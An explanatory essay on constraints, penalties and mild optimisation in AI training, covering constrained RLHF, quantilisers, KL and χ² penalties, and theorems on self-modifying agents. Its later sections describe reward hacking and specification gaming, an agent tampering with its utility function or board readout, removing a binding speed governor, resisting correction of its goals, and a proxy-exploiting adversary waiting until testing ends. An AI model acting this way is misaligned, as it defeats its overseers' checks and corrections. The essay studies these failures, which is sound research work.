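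Engineers who train large neural networks often handle requirements by adding the constrained quantity to the objective with a fixed weight. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* that this is the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. They exempt penalties that apply only when a constraint is violated, as the robot's does.

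A fixed weight penalises the whole quantity, including the part within the limit, so the robot incurs a penalty for every parcel. A weight of 4 gives 6 parcels an hour, as the designer wanted, but a weight of 3 gives 7 and a weight of 5 gives 5. A weight can therefore be too large as well as too small. When the reward is concave and the limits define a convex set, there is a correct weight to find, called the shadow price.

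With neural networks, there is no guarantee that any penalty weight will give the best solution that meets the constraint. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some limit. If the limit is 0.5, the best choice is x = 0.52, where cos x is 0.87. Suppose a penalty replaces the limit, so that the problem is to minimise cos x + c sin x. For any weight c below 1, the solution is x = π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. For any c above 1, it is x = 0, where sin x is 0 and none of the allowance is used, so no weight gives 0.52. Penalising only the excess over 0.5 would work, but the weight would have to be more than 1.73, which is three times the shadow price.

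This is a worse failure than the one in the A and B example, where the right policy at least tied for best. Randomising between the two extremes would turn this problem into that one. Choosing each extreme half the time keeps the average of sin x at 0.5 and gives an average loss of only 0.5, compared with 0.87 at x = 0.52. But meeting the requirement on average doesn't help if a particular network has to meet it.

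Ramirez and colleagues also object that finding an acceptable weight can take several training runs. In one experiment, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero. A search that kept halving the range of possible weights took five full training runs to find an acceptable one, while a method that enforced the constraint directly needed one. In two small timing tests, the constrained method took about 5% and 2% longer per run. Their more fundamental objection is that a poor weight may produce a good solution to the wrong problem, whereas a poor learning rate only affects how well the right problem is solved.

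There are serious objections to replacing fixed penalties with hard constraints. Fixed penalty weights work with standard software, and a little tuning often gives an acceptable result. Many quantities, such as the length of an answer, are preferences with no natural threshold, so they don't need a hard limit. Constrained methods can also be unstable, and a network that meets a constraint on its training data may break it on new data.

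They answer this last objection by saying that fixed weights don't generalise any better. That is true, but it means constraints can be defended only as a way to specify a requirement, not to guarantee it. The evidence on cost comes from small experiments and may not carry over to the largest models. The argument about meaning doesn't depend on experiments. If the designer would reject any network that breaks a limit, however well it performs, a fixed weight misstates what she wants.

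### Adjusting the penalty during training

The usual method for enforcing a constraint still uses a penalty, but changes it as training goes on. After each round, the designer's program raises the penalty λ if the agent broke the limit and lowers it if there was room to spare. For the robot, the rule is

new λ = max(0, λ + η(x − 6)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment and the robot pays λ for every parcel. Starting at λ = 0 with η = 0.5, the robot delivers 10 parcels an hour, then 8, 7, 6.5 and 6.25, while λ climbs towards 4. The program finds the shadow price without anyone having to know it. If the underlying reward then doubles, the robot jumps to 8 parcels, and λ starts to rise again, this time towards 8. The robot returns to the limit gradually, through 7.5 and 7.1. An adjustable penalty thus restores a constraint after a change, but the robot breaks it in the meantime.

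In the A and B example, the penalty never settles. With η = 0.1, each round of A raises λ by 0.07 and each round of B lowers it by 0.03. The machine switches to B when λ rises above 1 and back to A when λ falls below 1. Three rounds of A raise λ as much as seven rounds of B lower it, so over time the machine takes A in 30% of rounds. The limit holds on average, but in every round the machine follows one of the two wrong policies.

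Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this works in general if some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. In the long run, the constraints hold with probability one, and the average reward falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to η. But one can't stop the process and keep the latest policy, since it may be "always A". They therefore treat λ as part of the agent's state, train a policy that chooses actions based on λ, and keep adjusting λ after deployment. The penalty then records how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. In their test, an agent patrolled four regions that required at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time, and all 100 runs met all four requirements.

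Training the policy and the penalty together is more common, and the result depends on how quickly each changes. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), the policy learns quickly while the penalty rises slowly until the agent meets the constraint. Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions, and found that a slow penalty leaves the policy swinging between its extremes. When he made the penalty fast and the policy slow, the policy settled on the right mixture of actions, though slowly and with worrying oscillations. He had not seen a complete proof that this always works.

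An adjustable penalty is certain to reach the optimal policy only if the ideal penalty leaves a single best policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes it as certain to do so given unlimited data, because constrained decision processes have no *duality gap*, which means that with the ideal penalty, the best penalised total equals the best total under the constraint. The A and B example has no gap either, but its ideal penalty doesn't identify the right policy. If the machine takes A a fraction a of the time, its total at a penalty of 1 is a − (a − 0.3), which is 0.3 whatever a is, and the best permitted policy also earns 0.3.

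### Constrained training of language models

An early application to language models aimed instead to stop optimisation before it did harm. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small model even then, to continue everyday conversations. They scored each reply on its similarity to a reference reply and on whether it had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They used a separate average of other text-quality measures in place of human judgement.

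When researchers trained the model on either score alone, quality rose and then fell, as in the Goodhart drops described earlier. They then used the score at which quality peaked as a constraint. In the most successful version, the model had to hit the target on both scores exactly while staying as close as possible to the original model. Adjustable weights kept each score near its target.

This version ended with higher quality than ordinary training with fixed weights, even though both methods had the same number of preliminary runs. It was also more stable when training ran three times as long. Moving the targets up or down by 10% made the results worse, so the method depended on setting them correctly. Another version, which maximised the scores up to the targets, did less well, probably because its training was unstable. The researchers had to bound the weights to keep them from swinging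 too far.

An adjustable penalty can enforce a target, but someone still has to supply the target. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that finding the score at which quality peaks requires some access to the true measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts their method to a reward model that is itself a language model, and also has to compare the scores with those of a "gold" model to find the peak.

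They also acknowledge that their method guarantees convergence only for the average of all the policies visited in training. This is a problem for language models, because companies release the final policy. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, show that the final policy can fail to converge. In their simplest example, the policy and the penalty circle the solution and move slightly further from it at each step. If each step increases the distance by half a per cent, the distance grows by a factor of about 145 over a thousand steps.

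Their remedy is to base each update on a prediction of the next one, which damps the circling. They prove that the last policy then converges to the best one if training can reach every distribution of answers. For a real network, which can't represent every distribution, they prove that the last policy ends up near the best one, at a distance that depends on the errors in estimation and in the network itself.

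A fixed penalty can sometimes make a constraint hold. The KL penalty that usually keeps a language model close to its original version also discourages extreme policies. As Li and colleagues note, each fixed set of weights then has exactly one best policy. Suppose the machine in the A and B example starts by choosing evenly, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1. A penalty of 1.085 per unit of harm then makes it take A 30% of the time. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses this property to calculate the right weights first and then train the model once, with no constraint.

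However, the correct charge depends on how hard the machine optimises. If the weight on the KL penalty drops to 0.01, the machine pursues reward more strongly. A charge of 1.085 then reduces A to 0.02% of choices, and the correct charge becomes 1.0085. The margin for error shrinks in proportion to the weight and disappears when there is no KL penalty.

All these methods assume that the agent can meet the constraint. If B did 0.4 units of harm instead of none, no policy could keep the average down to 0.3, and λ would rise for ever. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this problem for starting states from which an agent can't stay safe. In those states the penalty tends to infinity, and the task reward no longer has any influence.

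### When nothing may outweigh the constraint

Some people would choose that outcome on purpose. Under *absolute priority*, also called lexicographic priority, an agent compares its options on safety first and uses reward only to break ties, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letters only when the first letters match. No increase in reward can then outweigh a violation, so the designer doesn't have to forecast shadow prices.

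Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: General Alignment Has Hit a Ceiling*, advocate this ordering for language models in high-risk settings. They object that in a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for a severe breach of safety. They cite a finding that about 40% of the code from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, had exploitable security flaws. They blame the weighted sum, but other causes, such as flawed code in the training data, could also explain the figure.

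Absolute priority works well if the agent knows for certain which options break the constraint, because it can discard those and take the best of the rest. It runs into difficulty when every option has some risk of breaking the constraint.

Suppose one option has a 0.001001 chance of causing a violation and a reward of 1,000, while another has a 0.001000 chance and a reward of zero. An agent that puts avoiding violations above any amount of reward takes the second option, giving up 1,000 points to reduce the risk by one in a million. It would give up a billion points for the same reduction. An agent with a finite penalty would choose the second option only if the penalty were more than a billion points.

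Almost every choice would be like this, because two complicated plans almost never carry exactly the same risk. Ties would be rare, so the reward would rarely matter, and the agent would in effect only minimise risk. It also could not measure the differences that decided its choices. Even a billion trials of the first option would leave a standard error of about one in a million, as large as the difference between the two options, so noise in the agent's estimates would often determine its choice.

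### Risk thresholds

The natural reply is to set a threshold, such as treating any risk up to 0.002 as acceptable. Both options then meet it, so the agent takes the 1,000 points. Bao and colleagues also describe their priority rule as a cap on risk, enforced by an adjustable penalty.

Below the threshold, though, safety no longer counts. The agent will accept a risk of 0.002 over one of 0.0001 for a single extra point of reward, so it tends to use up the whole allowance. Like any binding constraint, a binding threshold has a shadow price. Suppose the options are a risk of 0.001 with no reward and a risk of 0.006 with a reward of 1,000. If the threshold applies to the average, the agent takes the risky option 20% of the time, as in the A and B example. Raising the threshold from 0.002 to 0.003 would add 200 points per decision, or 200,000 points for each additional violation expected. A designer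 who refuses to raise it has judged that avoiding one violation is worth at least that much, although she may never have worked out the figure.

A threshold for each decision also lets risk build up. A thousand independent decisions, each with a risk of 0.002, have an 86% chance of causing at least one violation. An agent might get a dangerous project approved by dividing it into small steps. A limit on the total risk prevents this, but a total of 0.002 over a thousand decisions leaves only two in a million for each. If even the safest option carries a risk of 0.001, the agent will soon have no permitted option, and doing nothing has its own risks. The designer then has to add a rule for that case. A rule to choose the least risky option would bring back absolute priority, even when a slightly riskier option might do far more good.

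Treating nearly equal risks as ties is no better. If the agent ignores differences below 0.0001, someone can offer it a hundred options in turn, each with slightly more reward than the last and 0.00009 more risk. It will accept every one and end with 0.009 more risk, though it would have refused the last option if offered it at the start. Sorting risks into fixed bands prevents this, but two almost identical risks may fall into different bands, and the agent will again give up any amount of reward for a trivial difference in risk.

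The designer could instead give absolute priority to constraints on the agent's own actions. A robot can usually tell whether a planned route enters the staff canteen, so it can follow an absolute ban on such routes without comparing tiny risks. But the ban only excludes the routes that its wording covers.

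## Under what conditions does a constraint stay in force?

A constraint is *stable* if it still achieves what its designer wanted when the reward shifts slightly, optimisation gets stronger, new options appear or the agent itself changes. For example, a rule that keeps the robots out of the staff canteen today may have to work next year with a different reward function, a better route planner, a fleet of vans, and robots that can rewrite their own software. A constraint can be stable against some of these changes but not others. It can also fail even though the agent obeys its exact wording, because stability depends on whether the designer's purpose is met.

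### A shift in the reward

At the hospital warehouse, a tonne of stationery earned 2 points and a tonne of medicine earned 1, so the robots filled their 1.5-tonne capacity with stationery. Suppose the designer wants them to carry only medicine and subtracts w points for each tonne of stationery. A tonne of stationery then earns 2 − w points, and a tonne of medicine still earns 1.

The all-medicine corner, (0, 1.5), is best if the reward arrow lies inside the corner's normal cone. One edge of the cone points along (1, 1), where the two goods are worth the same, and the other points along (−1, 0), where medicine is worth nothing. The *margin* is the angle between the reward arrow and the nearest edge of the cone, which is how far the reward can turn before the best load changes.

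| Penalty w | Reward per tonne (stationery, medicine) | Best load | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5, 1 | All stationery | None (11° outside the cone) |
| 1.1 | 0.9, 1 | All medicine | 3° |
| 2.4 | −0.4, 1 | All medicine | 67° |
| 3 | −1, 1 | All medicine | 45° |
| 20 | −18, 1 | All medicine | 3° |

A penalty of 0.5 doesn't change the load at all. At 1.1 the robots switch entirely to medicine, but if the value of stationery then rises by a tenth, from 2 to 2.2, they switch back entirely. Before that rise, someone who watched only the loads couldn't tell a penalty of 1.1 from one of 3.

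The margin shrinks again for large penalties because the reward gets close to the cone's other edge, beyond which the robots would carry nothing. But whether the penalty is 3 or 20, the value of medicine has to fall by a full point before the robots stop carrying it. The larger penalty therefore does no harm if errors stay the same size in points, but it is more fragile if errors grow with the largest number in the reward function.

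A constraint can also stay in force when a small change in the reward would change the exact optimum. Suppose an agent chooses 50 quantities, each between 0 and 1. At any corner of this 50-dimensional cube, the margin (the smallest turn in the reward's direction that changes the optimum) is at most about 8°. But if the constraint only requires one particular quantity to be zero, half the corners satisfy it. A reward that depends only on making that quantity smaller can turn by almost 90° before the constraint fails, although the other 49 quantities may change many times during that turn.

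A hard ban on stationery would hold under any reward function, because it removes every load containing stationery from the feasible set. No reward can therefore outweigh a hard constraint, but the constraint can still fail when new options appear or the agent changes.

### Stronger optimisation

One way to weaken an optimiser is to reward it for randomness, as Karwowski and colleagues did in one version of their experiments. The bonus is the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, multiplied by a *temperature*, α. For a single decision, this gives the same exponential rule as their other version. If two actions differ by one point, the agent takes the worse one 26.9% of the time when α is 1, and 0.0045% of the time when α is 0.1.

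No action's probability ever reaches zero, so the policy stays strictly inside the polytope of occupancy measures. It approaches the boundary as the temperature falls. Whether this helps or hurts a constraint depends on which option the reward favours. Suppose the hospital robots choose each day between a full load of medicine and a full load of stationery:

| Penalty w | Medicine days at temperature 1 | Medicine days at temperature 0.1 |
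|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.06% |
| 1.1 | 54% | 82% |
| 3 | 95% | Almost 100% |

Stronger optimisation makes the constraint hold better when the penalty is 1.1 or 3, but makes it fail when the penalty is 0.5. A trial at temperature 1 would do little to reveal this, because a penalty of 0.5 still produces medicine on about a third of the days. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that some proxy failures are particularly hard to observe when optimisation is weak. For example, an adversary who exploits the proxy has a reason to wait until testing is over.

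Randomness also offers little protection when there are many bad options. At temperature 1, an option 10 points worse than the best has only 0.0045% of the best option's probability. But with a million such options, the agent will choose one of them about 98% of the time.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimisation is probably not worthwhile, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and execution. It describes a narrower alternative, *myopic* training, which never updates the agent on outcomes beyond a short horizon, so training gives the agent no incentive to pursue elaborate schemes that succeed only later. The paper cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which myopic training, combined with feedback on whether each step deserved approval, avoided multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents. One of their tasks was test-driven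 development, in which a programmer writes tests and then the code to pass them.

### Good enough

An agent could also stop once it has done well enough, which is called *satisficing*. Suppose an agent gets 1 point if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains why Yudkowsky doesn't expect this agent to stop after painting one car.

An agent whose reward can never exceed 1 will still maximise its probability of success. The world is uncertain, so the agent can never be sure that it has succeeded, and a plan with a 99.99% chance of success has a higher expected reward than one with a 99.9% chance. If there is always a slightly better plan that takes slightly more energy, the agent will use all the energy it can get.

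The designer could penalise effort. If building a second painting robot loses the agent 0.001 points and raises the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, the gain is only 0.0009 expected points, so the robot isn't worth building. But the agent then has a reason to find kinds of effort that the penalty doesn't count. Similarly, according to Arbital, an agent that maximises will try to reduce measured side effects to zero when they are penalised, which may break the measure if it has even a subtle flaw.

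A better version of satisficing puts the threshold on expected reward and accepts any plan that scores at least 0.95. This allows the agent to paint the car and stop, but it also allows plans that score 0.99999999. The agent might reach such a plan because it takes the highest-ranked suggestion at some step in its reasoning, which is often as easy to program as picking a good one at random.

For a satisficer, building a maximiser as a helper, or becoming one, may also pass the threshold. Arbital calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer can approve of remaining a satisficer but can also approve of other designs. The worry dates back to at least 2011, when Stuart Armstrong wrote "Satisficers want to become maximisers", one of the posts listed under *Mild Optimization*. "Want" is too strong if the agent is indifferent between acceptable plans.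 But indifference provides no protection, because any small advantage, such as a helper that saves the agent some computation, could lead it to choose a maximiser.

*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes SatisfIA, a project that tries to design agents that fulfil goals given as constraints without maximising an objective function. Such a design is stable only if the method for choosing among acceptable plans does not reintroduce maximisation.

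### Picking at random from the best

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise answer called a *quantiliser*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the problem she started from, which is that an agent that maximises its stock market winnings does so regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts from a *base distribution*, such as a record of what people have done. Suppose people have driven the warehouse robots by remote control for 10,000 shifts. A 1% quantiliser ranks the shifts by parcels delivered, takes the top 100 and copies one of them at random. If one driver sped through the canteen during a shift and delivered the most parcels, a maximiser limited to the same record would copy that shift every time, while the quantiliser would copy it 1% of the time.

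If the base distribution gives an action probability D(a), a quantiliser that uses the top fraction q chooses it with probability at most D(a)/q. With q = 1 the agent imitates people, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over actions that people sometimes take. *Embedded Agency* observes that this makes it possible to trust a whole class of actions without trusting any particular action in it.

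Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee. An action's hidden cost is whatever the proxy fails to subtract, and the guarantee assumes that this is never negative. A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution, so the expected hidden cost grows by a factor of at most 1/q. If the recorded shifts have an average hidden cost of 0.02 points, a 1% quantiliser's average is at most 2 points. Taylor also proved that, when hidden costs can be arbitrarily large, no strategy that departs equally far from the base distribution has a better guarantee. A strategy that takes actions with zero probability in the base distribution has no guarantee.

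The guarantee depends on the proxy never underrating an action. Suppose half the shifts are careful, with a hidden benefit of 100 points, and half are hasty, with a hidden loss of 100. The average hidden loss is zero, so the record looks safe. But if the hasty shifts deliver more parcels, a 50% quantiliser always copies a hasty one and loses 100 points. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and losses have no limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either imitation or full optimisation has the best guarantee.

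He also tested quantilisers on three simple tasks with flawed proxies. One rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forwards, so the maximiser leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored for ever. The third rewarded a car for being far to the right, and the maximiser parked on a hill short of the finishing line.

The quantilisers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. Compared with imitation, a 1% quantiliser did substantially better at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse at driving and at pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The abstract's claim that quantilisation outperformed the baselines is therefore too strong. The results are also only weak evidence against the theory, because these quantilisers learned from a limited sample of human play and only approximated the ideal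 quantiliser.

A quantiliser's protection weakens with repeated use. If an agent quantilises separately at each of ten decisions with q = 0.1, a sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as in the base distribution. Carey avoids this by treating a whole policy as one action.

Quantilising also partly addresses the objection about helpers. If one in a billion plans in the base distribution builds a maximiser, a 1% quantiliser picks such a plan at most one time in ten million. A satisficer has no comparable limit. However, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilisers among the decision rules it analyses, so milder selection alone shouldn't exempt an agent from arguments about seeking power.

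The main difficulty is finding a trustworthy base distribution, which *Embedded Agency* leaves as an open question. People have no record of safe attempts at tasks nobody has done before. Arbital notes that if good long-run outcomes are very unlikely under the status quo, a quantiliser will tend not to achieve them.

### How to measure distance from a trusted policy

Training methods for language models use a similar idea when they penalise the KL divergence from the original model. A quantiliser's KL divergence from its base distribution is the natural logarithm of 1/q, or about 4.6 for q = 1%. A KL limit of 4.6 restricts a policy's average departure from the base distribution, but it allows much larger departures on rare actions than the quantiliser does. If an action has a base probability of one in a billion, the quantiliser takes it at most once in ten million times, but a policy that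 takes it a fifth of the time and otherwise follows the base distribution still meets the KL limit.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. How much the KL divergence must grow to raise the average proxy reward depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. Their probability falls at least exponentially with size if the distribution is light-tailed, and more slowly than any exponential if it is heavy-tailed.

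Their construction raises the probability of outcomes above some threshold t to c/t and leaves relative probabilities otherwise unchanged. Outcomes above t add at least c/t × t = c to the average, however large t is. The table uses c = 10 and compares two invented error distributions:

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL if the old chance was 1/t³ | KL if the old chance was e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
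| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail in the third column, the policy can gain at least about ten points of proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. It acts like the original policy nearly all the time and occasionally produces an output with an enormous error. With the light tail, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10. Since c can be any number, the gain with the heavy tail has no limit, and true utility need not improve at all.

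Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit. The result can fail without independence. If large errors occur only in outputs of middling quality, selecting for very high proxy rewards will mostly select those outputs. The researchers think dependence of this kind may explain why true quality fell under strong optimisation in other experiments with language models.

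"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open reward models on up to 30,000 random texts and 16,000 texts written by a language model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, though one model's results on random text were ambiguous. The paper also reports a search for texts with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of more than 13 but raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

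The heavy-tail theorem shows only that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, so training may not find one. A designer can also rule out the problem by capping the reward, but the cap can introduce another error. Real trading profits, for example, are heavy-tailed, and an agent with a capped reward would receive the same reward however far a gain or loss went beyond the cap.

Laidlaw and colleagues instead measure distance with a χ² penalty, which grows much faster than KL on rare actions. The penalty is 99 for a 1% quantiliser but about 40 million for a policy that takes a one-in-a-billion action a fifth of the time.

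Laidlaw and colleagues measure distance between occupancy measures, because a small change in actions can lead to very different states. In their insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step had action probabilities close to the base policy's, yet the patients' glucose levels ended far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee a general lower bound on true reward.

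The results for insulin, in thousands of points of true reward, show the difference:

| Training method | True reward |
|---|---|
| Proxy with no penalty | −599.0 |
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| KL penalty on action probabilities | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on action probabilities | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on occupancy measures | −48.9 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy measures | −47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −43.4 |

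Most of the gain here came from measuring occupancy, and the choice between χ² and KL mattered less. Kwa and colleagues point out that KL still handles heavy tails poorly when applied to occupancy.

With the χ² method, fully maximising the lower bound can't make true reward worse than the base policy's, because the bound holds for every policy and is zero for the base policy. This doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the base policy may already have the highest bound. The bound also depends on the correlation and the divergence, which are both hard to estimate.

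### New options

When an optimiser gains new options, one of them may score higher on the proxy than anything available before. A constraint then stays in force only if it also covers the new options.

Suppose the hospital forbids its robots to carry stationery in their trays and then buys a van that they can load and send out. The robots can now send stationery out in the van without breaking the rule. A ban on stationery leaving the building would have covered the van, even if nobody had foreseen the purchase.

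A limit on outcomes makes the agent responsible for what other people do. If robots must keep stationery from leaving the building, they have a reason to lock the door, because a nurse could carry out a box of envelopes by hand. A limit on the robots' own actions, such as a ban on using canteen routes, doesn't create that incentive and is easier to check.

Limits on an agent's actions are weak because other machines can do what the agent may not, as with the helpers that flooded the workshop. The designer can extend the limit to every machine that the agent builds, instructs or pays. That is enough for a complete ban, since ten helpers that each carry no stationery carry none in total. But if ten helpers each inherit a limit of 50 kilograms, together they can move 500, so for quantities the designer has to make the agent and all its helpers share one allowance.

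Limits on optimisation also need to cover any agents that the agent builds. By Arbital's standard, an agent would not count as mild if it built a second agent that maximised, even if building it took little effort. It might still count as mild if the second agent were no less mild than itself. The article describes this boundary as hard to draw. A thermostat also pushes part of the world towards a target, so an agent can add optimisation to its surroundings without building anything that resembles a successor.

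A quantiliser never takes an action that is missing from its base distribution, because that action has a probability of zero. This also stops it from using good new options until someone adds them to the distribution. The protection depends on familiar actions having the same consequences as before. If a button that used to open a storeroom now starts a furnace, the record of people safely pressing it doesn't show that pressing it is still safe.

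### When the agent changes itself

A constraint may also depend on software or hardware that the agent can alter. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study an agent whose every action has two parts: it does something in the world, and it chooses the policy or utility function that it will use at the next step. (A utility function plays the same role here as a reward function, but depends on the history of actions and observations.)

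Their example is a chess agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest value. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have then. Typing the command is optimal for this agent, because every situation will then count as perfect.
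- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if its policy could not change. It is indifferent to the command, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and predicts how the change would affect its later actions. It doesn't type the command, because its future self would have no reason to win at chess.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent with an optimal initial policy changes itself only in ways that keep its actual behaviour optimal by its original utility function. If a new policy would act worse after some possible observation, choosing it would give lower expected utility than keeping the old one, because the agent gives every observation some probability. The same argument applies at each later step.

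An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that the agent would change itself only if it strictly gained by doing so. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption, so their result also covers changes that leave the agent no better or worse off. For example, an agent may still rewrite itself to run faster if its behaviour stays as good.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that neither its beliefs about the world nor its utility function depend on which modifications it has made. It also lets the agent make any modification at any time, which exaggerates what real systems can do but makes the result stronger. The theorem doesn't cover modifications by other people, and it doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its observations. For example, the chess agent might leave its utility function alone but alter the board program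 to report a win.

Whether a constraint stays in force depends partly on whether it is a penalty or a filter. Suppose a robot earns one point per delivery and can make 12 deliveries in ten minutes at 2 metres per second, or 30 at 5 metres per second. If its utility function subtracts 0.05 points for each second of speeding, driving fast for the whole ten minutes loses 30 points and brings the total to zero. A realistic agent has no reason to delete this penalty, because it would judge the deletion by its current utility function, which still includes the penalty. It would expect its future self to speed and score 0 points instead of 12.

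Now suppose that the utility function counts only deliveries and a separate governor blocks speeds above 2 metres per second. Removing the governor would raise the total from 12 to 30 by the agent's present utility function, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep the governor. The same foresight that leads the agent to preserve a penalty gives it a reason to remove a filter whenever the filter is binding, meaning that it lowers the utility the agent can achieve. The designer has to make the governor impossible for the agent to remove, or make the utility function penalise tampering with it. If a filter isn't binding, the agent has no reason either to remove it or to keep it.

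A corresponding drawback of penalties is that a realistic agent will resist people who want to correct its utility function. Everitt and colleagues note that if the utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent has a reason to stop the learning. It may also stop exploring if exploration lowers expected utility. By the same reasoning, a realistic agent that judged the future by today's penalty would resist an adjustable penalty like the one described earlier, because a higher penalty would make it act less in line with its present goal.

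An agent's reason to preserve a penalty helps only if the penalty is right. If people set a speed governor too high, they can reset it, provided the agent leaves it in place. But if the utility function penalises speeding only in the aisles, a realistic agent will preserve that function, including its lack of a penalty for speeding at the loading bay.

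## Do trained AI systems behave like the optimiser in these models?

A realistic agent preserves a penalty for speeding because the penalty is part of the utility function it acts on. Engineers can't simply install a utility function in a neural network. They choose a reward function and a training method, and training produces a network that did well in the training situations. That network may differ from the optimiser in the theorems in its objective, how it searches, which options it represents and how close it gets to the optimum.

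The theorems usually assume a fixed objective, but engineers retrain reward models and adjust penalties during training, and a language model takes instructions from each user. The theorems also assume that the optimiser can compare every option in a known feasible set, whereas training mostly compares options that the policy has tried. The policy may still be far from the best one when training ends.

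Policy-gradient methods show how much the search matters. After each action, the simplest of them changes the network's parameters by

η × R × ∇ log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, R is the return that followed, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose the warehouse robot takes a faster route through the loading bay with probability p, and otherwise uses the aisles. On average, an update raises the score that the network gives the bay in proportion to p(1 − p) times the bay's advantage in reward. If p is a half, p(1 − p) is 0.25. If p is 1 in 100,000, it is about 0.00001, so the robot learns to prefer the bay 25,000 times more slowly. A planner with a map would take the bay at once, but the trained robot may keep to the aisles for years.

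Some of these results assume more thorough optimisation than others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem applies to a machine that has finished optimising, so a network that stops early may leave an attribute missing from its reward function well above its lower bound. A Goodhart drop only requires training to follow the proxy roughly and to continue long enough to hit a boundary and change direction, as in Karwowski and colleagues' small environments.

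### What reward does to a network

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained network doesn't have to represent or pursue reward. In the formula above, reward is a multiplier that determines how strongly an action becomes more or less likely. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward, and he doubts that training usually produces one.

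Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button changes its network. It could now press the button itself, but training has strengthened its pursuit of clean floors, not button presses. Pressing the button would also turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of picking up rubbish, so a robot that cares about clean floors has a reason not to press it.

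Some learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that the proofs require far more exploration than any real agent could survive, because trying every action even once would soon destroy it. He adds that if the proofs applied to people, learning would force them to cross the world to take cocaine.

Another reply to Turner is that training selects for high reward. He answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in training, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things.

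This argument changes what we should expect a penalty to do. Suppose the robot loses points for speeding in the aisles. In the earlier models, it weighs those points against extra deliveries, so it speeds wherever the penalty doesn't apply. A trained robot might instead have learned a habit of slowing down, and the penalty alone doesn't determine which habit it learns. It might have learned to slow down near people, in which case it would also do so in the loading bay, where its designers forgot to write a penalty. But it might equally have learned to slow down where the floor has yellow lines, and would then speed through an aisle where the paint had worn off.

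Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn without an explicit model of the world. Critics point out that a network trained this way can still learn an internal procedure that plans for reward. Turner has since conceded that language models can already think about rewards and tests when reinforcement learning begins, because they have read a huge amount of text, and that training may strengthen those thoughts.

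### Agents that pursue a high score

Turner also thinks the nearest unblocked strategy is mainly a problem for agents designed to search for the plans a grader will score highest. The grader may be a person, a network or a formula.

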